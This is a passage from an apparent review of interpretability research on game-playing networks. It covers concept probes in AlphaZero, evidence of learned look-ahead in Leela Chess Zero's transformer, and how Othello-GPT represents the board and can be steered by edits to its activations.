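McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for 116 concepts of their own and for the components of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation function. The concepts ranged from having both bishops to king safety. They trained a separate probe for each of the network's 20 blocks at many points in training, which showed when in training and in which block a concept became readable. They used the raw input and the untrained network as baselines.

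Many concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network for the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, probe scores rose steeply over roughly the first ten blocks of the network and then levelled off. The later blocks remain mostly unexplained. In another test, the researchers predicted the network's value from the difference in piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, the best weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. King safety, threats and mobility gained much weight only from about 32,000 steps, well after material did.

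McGrath and colleagues made no interventions, so these results don't show that the network uses the concepts. Two of the results do hint at look-ahead. The probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one move kept improving through the later blocks. Another probe, trained to reproduce Stockfish's total score, made its 12 largest errors in White's favour in positions where White could recapture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can count that queen as present because its search plays out exchanges before relying on the count. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for a queen that is about to be captured.

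### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for human concepts can't find ideas that humans lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such ideas by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same tree. They looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that solves

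$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line. The constraint makes $v$ stand for something that the better plan has more of, and the minimum keeps most of its entries at zero.

The researchers tried to teach each of the resulting directions to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions, and eliminated 97.6% of them at this stage. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

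Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
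| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern imply at least 0.3, but the gain would still be distinguishable from zero.

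It's less clear what the grandmasters learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move to h6 and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate win. A player who has studied a few such solutions may simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility. They could have tested it by comparing these grandmasters with a second group who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions.

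### Strong play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how well a network can play without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each, which produced 15.3 billion values. A transformer with 270 million weights learned to predict these values from the board and the move. To play, it evaluates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

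The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. In fast games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The gap may arise partly because humans tend to resign lost games while programs play on, and partly because programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network sometimes played aimlessly in won positions because many moves looked equally winning, so when its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, it played Stockfish's choice among them.

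Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without their search. "Value only" in the table means that the program plays each legal move, evaluates the resulting position and chooses the best:

| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

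Ruoss and colleagues' network scored 2299, and Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move scored 2711. Search therefore still adds a lot, but Leela's policy alone is stronger than nearly all human players. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, did better with a transformer designed for the chessboard. Their largest network scored 2347 from its policy alone, using about a thirtieth of the computation per move that Ruoss and colleagues' network needs.

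Strength like this doesn't prove that a network looks ahead. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, playing Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as virtually won, and it continued to do so for over 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and estimated the chance of a draw at 76%. Looking a few moves ahead would probably not reveal such a draw, since nothing happens for so long, so the network more likely recognises the formation.

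Ruoss and colleagues got equally ambiguous results when they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. More layers allow more steps of computation, which might allow deeper look-ahead. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Some depth clearly helps, but depth would also help a network that only recognised complicated patterns.

### Leela's transformer

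Better evidence comes from inside one of Leela's networks, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each word. At the input, each list records the piece on its square, along with facts such as castling rights and which squares a piece could reach from that square.

Squares exchange information through *attention*. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes, for square $i$,

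$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{32}} + b_{ij}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of numbers on square $j$, the matrices $W$ hold learned weights, and the softmax function turns the 64 scores for square $i$ into positive numbers that add up to one. So $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that square $j$ contributes to what square $i$ receives. Each head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ of these numbers, and the network has 360 heads.

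The term $b_{ij}$ is a correction that a small extra network computes from the whole position. Monroe and colleagues explain that chess needs this correction because which squares matter to each other depends on the pieces present, and distant squares have less to do with each other when pawns block the board. Many heads end up following the moves of a single kind of piece. A "rook head", for example, connects each square to the squares a rook could reach from it.

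The score of a move depends only on the network's final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. The network learned these scores from the visit counts of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. It was therefore trained to predict in one pass what a search would choose, which favors looking ahead if the network can do it.

### A knight sacrifice, square by square

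Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the large Leela network looks ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line, and kept only those that were hard for a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 weights but not for the large one. The small network had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, while the large network had to give each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles met these conditions.

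In one position, White plays a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with the h-pawn, which takes that pawn off the h-file. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows, so a network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board on which the solution fails for a subtle reason. They tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece, and kept changes that lowered the large network's probability for the solution to below 10% but barely affected the small network. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original, one square and layer at a time, and measured how much the log-odds of the correct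 move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

In the early layers, the patch mattered most on h6, where the two boards differ. In the last layers, it mattered most on g6, which the network uses to score the knight move. In the middle layers, it mattered most on h4, although the rook was still on d4 and the knight had not yet moved.

The same pattern held across the whole set. At layer 10, patching the square where the solver's next move would land lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of patching the most important other square, leaving out the changed square and the square of the immediate move. That lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is strict because they chose the most important of the 61 remaining squares separately for each puzzle.

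One attention head, in layer 12, seems to carry the information from h4 to g6. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention number links the corresponding pair of squares. When the researchers set only that number to zero, the log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero usually did much less. The single number is one of about 1.5 million in the network, so the effect is very precise. But in most puzzles, setting it to zero changed the log-odds much less, so the information must also travel by other routes.

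Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The researchers had identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by eye. In puzzles whose solutions ran beyond the third move, they blocked information from leaving the square where that move lands, but only in the heads for the piece that lands there. For a rook landing on h4, they would block the rook heads from passing on what h4 contains, except to the rook's starting square. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference.

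Finally, they trained a probe to name the square of the solver's next move from the activations. It scores each square $y$ with

$$h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t} + c$$

where $h_y$ holds the activations of that square, $h_t$ those of the square where the immediate move lands, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The form copies the way an attention head compares two squares. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time on puzzles it had not trained on, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. In the conference version, Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for the network's value output, which shares the same layers.

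These are good experiments, but the selection of puzzles limits what they show. The researchers kept only 2.5% of the original puzzles, and puzzles are already unusual positions, so the 92% is not the share of all positions in which Leela looks two turns ahead. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved because, when the network goes wrong, there is no single line to search for in its activations.

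The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as in the capture on g6, compared with 47% of the original set. Every effect was weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the single number in the layer-12 head had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The dominant role of that single number may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

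### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by this kind of pattern. He numbered the squares where pieces land in order of first appearance, counting each player's turn as one move. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. A line in which all three moves land on different squares is 123.

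The layer-12 head mattered a lot in puzzles of type 112, especially those ending in checkmate, while no single head stood out in type 123. The effect of patching the fifth move's square in five-move lines also depended on the puzzle type. It was strong in type 11223, where two sacrifices follow one another, and almost absent in type 11233. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move's square when the moves just before it formed the sacrifice pattern.

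The seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles of that length, which he selected less strictly because long puzzles are rare. Patching the seventh move's square had a small but measurable effect. A probe recovered the square only slightly more often from the trained network than from an untrained one.

Jenner and colleagues had followed a single line of play, whereas a search compares several. To test whether the network does this, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it split its probability between two first moves, each with its own likely continuation. About 600 of four million Lichess puzzles met his conditions. Patching the follow-up move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as would be expected if the network compared both lines. The effects were smaller than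 in the earlier puzzles, and the groups he reports contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence that the network looks ahead along a single line.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

Cruz admits that his experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Pattern matching alone might solve the knight puzzle. The network's millions of training positions include kings behind an h-pawn, knights that could lure the pawn away and rooks that could swing across to the h-file. The network could learn to mark h4 as a square where a rook would be dangerous whenever these pieces stand in the right places, and to raise the score of the knight move when that mark is present. This would use only facts about the present board. Yet patching h4 would still hurt the network's play, an attention head would still link h4 to g6, and a probe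 could still predict h4.

Two findings make it less likely that the network relies on a large collection of separate tricks. The same head handles the sacrifice pattern at different points in a line, and blocking a rook's future square in the rook heads does far more damage than blocking it in the bishop heads. The network seems to have reusable parts that together relate one move to the next. Whether to call this planning or a very general kind of pattern matching is partly a choice of words.

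A more useful test would check whether the network represents the board as it would stand after the future moves. For example, after the capture on g6, Black's pawn is on g6 and the h-file is open. These studies recovered moves and their landing squares from the activations, but none recovered such a board. By the definition used here, the network does look ahead in many of these puzzles, since information about a later move helps determine the present one. But there is no evidence yet that it has a forward model like MuZero's.

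Researchers could look for a forward model by training a probe on future boards and scoring it only on the squares that the imagined moves change. They could then edit the activations so that the probe reads g6 as empty after the capture, and check whether the network stops preferring the knight move. Both steps would be harder than the Othello interventions described earlier, because the probe would have to account for which imagined line the activations represent.

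### Solutions that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* covers some that it fails, using the same network. The researchers cut the computation short after each layer by setting the output of all later layers to zero, and passed the result to the policy output. This gives a policy for every stage of the network, and each one can play chess:

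| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

More than half of the playing strength appears after layer 10, where information about later moves reaches the square of the current move. The type of move the policies favor also changes across layers. In one mate-in-two position, the early layers favored captures, layer 9 checks, and layer 12 a quiet rook move, while only the full network selected the winning knight sacrifice.

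Sometimes a middle layer ranks the winning move first, but the full network plays a different move. The researchers call these positions "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 of them using filters close to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required that the full network could find the rest of the solution once the first move had been played. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, the full network played a quiet move instead of the winning one.

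A middle layer could find such solutions by luck. There are more than a dozen intermediate policies, so one will sometimes be right for a bad reason. Early and middle layers tend to rank checks and captures highly, and most of the forgotten solutions are checks or captures. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the solver's next square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Luck in an early layer also can't explain the 63.4% of forgotten puzzles in which the solution was still ranked first after the last attention step and lost its place only in the final part of the last layer.

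So the network often has the right continuation in its activations and plays another move. To find out why, the researchers measured which kinds of move each layer prefers. For a concept $c$, such as the safety of one's own king according to Stockfish 8, they computed

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\left[c(s_m)-c(s)\right]$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move $m$, $s$ is the present position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. The early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. The late layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

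The researchers then shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution.

The 71.7% overstates the shift's benefit, because the network fails every puzzle in that set, so any change can only help. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, which give a fairer test, the same shift solved 519 more and lost 129 that the network had solved before. On puzzles not used to choose the shift's strength, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Shifts in random directions had far less effect. However, the shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that *no* layer had solved, so it must do more than recover solutions the network had already found. It probably makes the network more likely to attack in general, which helps in puzzles because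 so many are solved by a sacrifice.

The network learns to imitate a search, not to solve puzzles, but its preference for safe moves in the forgotten puzzles does not match that search. When the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network's own value output was also higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the policy's preferred move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. The preference for safety is probably a good rule for ordinary games that the network applies too widely.

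In actual play, Leela's search can correct the mistake by trying the sacrifice and evaluating what follows. It finds the forgotten solutions given enough simulations. It would find them sooner if it took its prior from the second-to-last layer. But on puzzles that the network already solves, the search is more efficient with the last layer's prior.

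## Othello-GPT: a board recovered from move lists

Unlike the Go and chess networks described so far, Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, such as "C4 C3 D3". Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to find out whether a network that only learns to continue sequences stores correlations between moves or represents the game that produces them. (Three of the team, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later proposed the definition of a learned world model discussed earlier.)

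### Training on move names

Othello-GPT is a small transformer with 8 layers. Each layer has 8 attention heads and 512 activations for every move in the list. The vocabulary is 60 move names, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. Each name starts as a random list of numbers. Nothing in the input shows that C4 and C3 are neighbours, that the squares form a grid, or that discs have colours.

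After every move, the network gives each of the 60 move names a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move that came next. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 human championship games.

On new games, the network trained on random games gave the highest probability to an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

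There are far too many Othello games to memorise, but a network might still rely on stored openings. To test this, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games, excluding one of the four possible first moves and so a quarter of the game tree. The new network's error rate was still only 0.02%, although none of the test sequences had appeared in its training data. Li and colleagues point out that different move orders can lead to the same board, so some test boards may have occurred in training. The test still rules out memorised move lists, as intended.

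The 0.01% covers only the network's first choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. Over 1,000 games, this was low at first but rose to 7.1% by move 58. Sampling moves from the network's policy would therefore produce illegal ones fairly often near the end of a game.

Passing is another weak point. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that the network's first choice was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% of those that followed a pass. The move list doesn't mark passes, so to get these positions right the network has to infer from the earlier moves that one player had no legal reply.

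### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, using the activations at the latest move. They tried linear probes and also nonlinear ones, which have an extra layer between the activations and the answer. These are the lowest error rates they found at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
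| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes have a lower error rate than the roughly 47% that would come from always answering "empty", but they do nearly as well on an untrained network. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, so the linear probes seem to recover little about colour.

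The nonlinear probes are much more accurate on the trained networks than on the untrained one. After the seventh layer, their error is 1.7% on the network trained on random games and about 26% on the untrained network. The trained network, rather than the probe, must therefore do most of the computation needed to track the flips. Its probe error also falls steadily from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, as it would if the network built up the board in stages.

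Li and colleagues' evidence that the network represents the board has held up, but their conclusion that the representation is essentially nonlinear turned out to be wrong.

### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues then intervened on single squares to test whether the network uses the board. In the earlier example, where the white disc on D4 is to read as black after C4 and C3, their method works like this:

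1. Run the network on the move list as far as layer 4, and take the activations $x$ at the latest move.
2. Compare the probe's output $p(x)$ with the desired board $B'$, which differs from the real one only at D4.
3. Change the activations a little in the direction that reduces the probe's error $\mathcal{L}$, and repeat. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

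4. Run the next layer. It also draws on the unchanged activations of earlier moves, so it may partly restore the white disc.
5. Repeat the edit after every later layer, then read the policy from the last one.

Black has five legal moves on the altered board: B2, C2, E6, F5 and F6. The score takes the network's five most probable moves and counts the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. If the edit had no effect, the network's top five would still be C2, D3, E6, F5 and some fifth move. D3 is now illegal, the fifth move probably is too, and B2 and F6 are missing, which makes four errors.

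Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on altered boards that a real game could reach and 1,000 on boards that no legal play could produce:

| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both lists have the same length, so for every illegal move on the network's list, a legal move is missing, which makes two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about six illegal moves per hundred tests.

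The unreachable boards are the best evidence, because no training game contained them. The edit also uses a probe trained only on the contents of squares, not on legal moves. The later layers must therefore compute the new legal moves from the edited board.

The same method can show which discs a prediction depends on. The researchers changed each disc in turn and measured how much the probability of a given move fell. For the network trained on random games, the discs with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. In the C4 C3 position, for instance, the prediction of D3 should depend on D4, the disc that move traps, and on D5, the black disc at the other end. The championship network showed a more scattered pattern, which makes sense because whether a move is strong depends on more of the board than whether it is legal.

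### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the representation was nonlinear. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he recounts noticing that some of the network's units were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. The unit made more sense as a detector for an opponent's disc on the first square and the current player's own disc on the second.

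Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this idea systematically by relabelling the squares. A disc is "mine" if it has the colour of the player about to move and "yours" if it has the other colour. Continuing the earlier opening with D3 and E3 shows how different these labels are from black and white:

| Last move | To move | Disc on E5 | Label of E5 | Disc on D4 | Label of D4 |
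|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | White | Yours | White | Yours |
| Black C4 | White | White | Mine | Black | Yours |
| White C3 | Black | White | Yours | White | Yours |
| Black D3 | White | White | Mine | Black | Yours |
| White E3 | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |

The disc on E5 stays white throughout, but its label changes after every move. D4 does the reverse for the first three moves: each move flips it, and its label stays the same. (A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved.)

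A linear probe for black and white cannot work on activations that use this code. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black if $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose a probe answers "black" whenever $am + bt > c$. To get both kinds of black disc right, it needs

$$a + b > c \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b > c$$

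and adding these shows that $c$ must be negative. To get both kinds of white disc right, it needs

$$a - b \le c \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b \le c$$

and adding these shows that $c$ cannot be negative. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$, or do something equivalent, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probes did so.

With the new labels, linear probes do slightly better than the nonlinear probes did with the old ones. Nanda and colleagues used Li and colleagues' trained network, while Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own and got almost the same result:

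| Probe | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues | Best accuracy, Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 98.7% | – |
| Linear, mine or yours | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The code suits the task because the rules of Othello treat both colours alike. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. A network that stored discs as black or white would have to combine each disc's colour with whose turn it is before it could find a legal move.

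However, labels that simply alternate are sometimes wrong, because a pass lets one colour place two discs in a row. Baldwin (2024) notes this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* and defines "mine" by who actually moves next.

Garg's 2026 study adds a stricter baseline than an untrained network. The baseline is a classifier that receives no activations, only a summary of the game that includes who placed a disc on each square and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped, and the classifier got about 80% of squares right. Garg's linear probe for black and white did worse, at 74.5%. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Only knowledge of the flips can close that gap, so this is strong evidence that the network has computed them.

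### Steering by adding a vector

With the right labels, the simpler intervention described at the start, adding a probe's direction to the activations, is enough. To turn D4 black when Black is to move, Nanda and colleagues would add the direction for "D4 is mine" at each layer. They repeated Li and colleagues' test with this edit and also tried erasing discs:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Gradient method | Adding a vector |
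|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Erasing a disc is a severe test, because discs never leave the board in Othello and the erased disc's name is still in the move list. The success of such a simple edit also reduces a concern about the original method, whose repeated small adjustments to hundreds of numbers might have pushed the network towards the desired output by some unnatural route. Adding one fixed vector is much less likely to do that.

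The edits sometimes change more than the intended square. In one of Baldwin's examples, changing a disc in the corner should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network wrongly lowered the probability of one of them. The direction for the corner overlapped with the direction for the square diagonally next to it, so the edit had flipped that disc too. The network's output was correct for the board that the probe recovered after the edit.

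Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, changed several discs at once by adding several vectors, with close to zero errors. In every test, they searched over ten strengths for each edited square, which makes low error counts easier to reach. The result still suggests that the directions for different squares are mostly independent.

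Lee and colleagues also asked whether the 192 directions, three for each square, share a common structure. Their probe scores label $c$ on square $s$ as

$$r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

where $r_s$ is a vector for the square, $f_c$ is a vector for the label that is the same on every square, and $B$ is a matrix computed linearly from the activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many weights as the ordinary linear probe.

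That saving overstates the structure they found. An ordinary probe needs only two directions per square to separate three labels, so a third of its weights are redundant. With 64 numbers per square, the new probe could copy any linear probe exactly. The real evidence for shared structure is that 52 numbers are enough. The learned square vectors also support it, because they form a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible.

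### Replacing the whole board

Baldwin went further and overwrote all 512 activations at the latest move. He chose a board from another game, worked backwards through the linear probe to find activations that would produce it, and inserted them after one of the network's layers. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, where the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. When he inserted the activations earlier, later layers mostly restored the original board, while activations inserted later lacked other information that the network needed.

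He also changed whose turn it was. A probe could read the next player with over 99% accuracy, and adding the direction for "Black to play" after the first layer made the following layers rebuild the board from Black's side. In one example, the network gave high probability to nearly all the legal moves but also to two illegal ones. Errors in its rebuilt board explain these mistakes.

In a third experiment, Baldwin trained a new network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a similar probe reached 93% on the original network, which had never trained on such games. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the board position, since discs pile up near the favoured corner. Adding a vector to change the network's corner preference worked only partly, and stronger edits made the network stop distinguishing legal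 moves from illegal ones.

Hazineh and colleagues found a clearer case of a network that represents the board without using it. They trained smaller networks, including a single-layer one that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered much of the board from this network, but editing the represented board did not change the network's moves in the expected way. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer. The network has probably finished using the board to choose its moves by the time it reaches those last layers.

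Their edits also had less effect late in the game, and they suggest that the network switches to simpler cues as the board fills up. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this, since from about move 30 the right set of legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. But when they edited late positions by adding a vector at each layer, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board alongside shortcuts.

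### Seven language models

All these results come from networks of the same basic design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the same games: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each one twice, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on text.

Every model trained on the full set of random games had an illegal first choice less than 0.1% of the time. For models trained on the championship games, the rate was between 3.3% and 13.7%. Starting from a model trained on text often made the results worse, especially when there were few training games.

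When GPT-2 started from random weights, its error rate was 26.8% with 20,000 random games and 13.6% with 200,000. Its error rate on the championship set was only 5.6%, even though that set has fewer than 200,000 games. Li and colleagues' championship network therefore probably did worse than their other network more because it had far less data than because strong players' games are a poor guide to the rules.

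Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by aligning their activations instead of using probes. They ran two models on the same games, took the activations from their final layers, and found the linear map that best turned one set into the other. They then measured how closely the mapped activations matched the other set using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. One version of the method used information about which activations belonged to the same position, and the other matched the two sets without it. The scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.97.

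Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. It seems weaker to me, or at least to answer a different question, because the method compares the models with each other, not with a board. Two models could agree because both store the move list in similar ways. The final layer is also where a model prepares its output, and models trained to predict the same moves should have similar outputs.

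The problem is worse because the comparison used networks trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, these networks' first choices were illegal between 27% and 38% of the time, so the networks did not share an accurate way of finding legal moves. The study does show that many kinds of language model can learn to produce legal Othello moves from move lists. Showing that they also represent the board would require repeating the probes and edits on the fully trained versions.

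### Two sets of rules in one network

Chawla and colleagues asked what happens when a single network has to learn two games. They used the same size of transformer and trained it on 20 million random games of each kind, without telling it which game it was seeing. The first game was usually ordinary Othello, and the second was one of three variants. They then trained separate linear probes for each game and compared the directions:

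| Second game | Difference from Othello | Similarity of directions | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two end discs of a trapped row flip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher |
| DelFlank | Trapped discs disappear, and a move needs only a neighbouring disc of one's own | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | Same rules, but the move names are scrambled | 0.03 | 0.98 |

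In Iago, the name "C4" might refer to a square on the other side of the board. The same arrangement of directions can point a different way in each game, so a similarity of 0.03, which is what two random sets of directions would give, does not show that the network keeps two unrelated boards. Chawla and colleagues therefore looked for the single rotation that best lined up one whole set with the other.

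A rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to make even random directions look alike. When the directions were shuffled first, the best rotation still gave a similarity of 0.68. The evidence that the two boards have the same structure is the gap between 0.68 and the 0.98 obtained without shuffling.

A further test makes this much more convincing. The researchers used a set of paired games to work out one rotation for the network's full activations, then gave the network new games of ordinary Othello and rotated its activations partway through the computation. When they did this at any layer except the last, the network predicted the scrambled names of the right moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions of those names were worse than random guessing.

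The two games with different rules also share a board representation. Chawla and colleagues could edit a DelFlank position with directions from the Othello probe nearly as well as with those from the DelFlank probe, despite the lower similarity. Sharing makes sense because the model has to track which player owns each disc in both games.

The problem is harder when the two games' rules conflict. Suppose a black move traps three white discs in a row. In Othello, all three turn black, but in NoMidFlip the middle one stays white. The same move list leads to two different boards, and the best prediction is a mixture of the legal moves on both. Chawla and colleagues found that the network's directions for a square differed more between the games when the square's state differed more often.

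They traced the network's choice between the two games to a short path through layers 4 and 5. For move lists that fitted both games, they examined the next moves that were legal in only one. Of the probability the network gave these moves, a share of 0.48 normally went to those legal in Othello. Adding vectors along the path raised this share to 0.68 or lowered it to 0.01, depending on the direction. So the network shares most of its board representation between the games and uses a small additional mechanism where they differ.

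This works because many NoMidFlip games stay legal in Othello for many moves. By contrast, only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in Othello after ten moves, so the network would gain almost nothing by tracking both boards on such a list. On these lists, the Othello probe was right about 99% of the time at layer 5, but the DelFlank probe only about 67%. Adding a vector for DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. The network can therefore still compute some of the DelFlank board, but it normally drops most of it when the moves look like Othello.

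## How Othello-GPT computes the board, and how coherent it is

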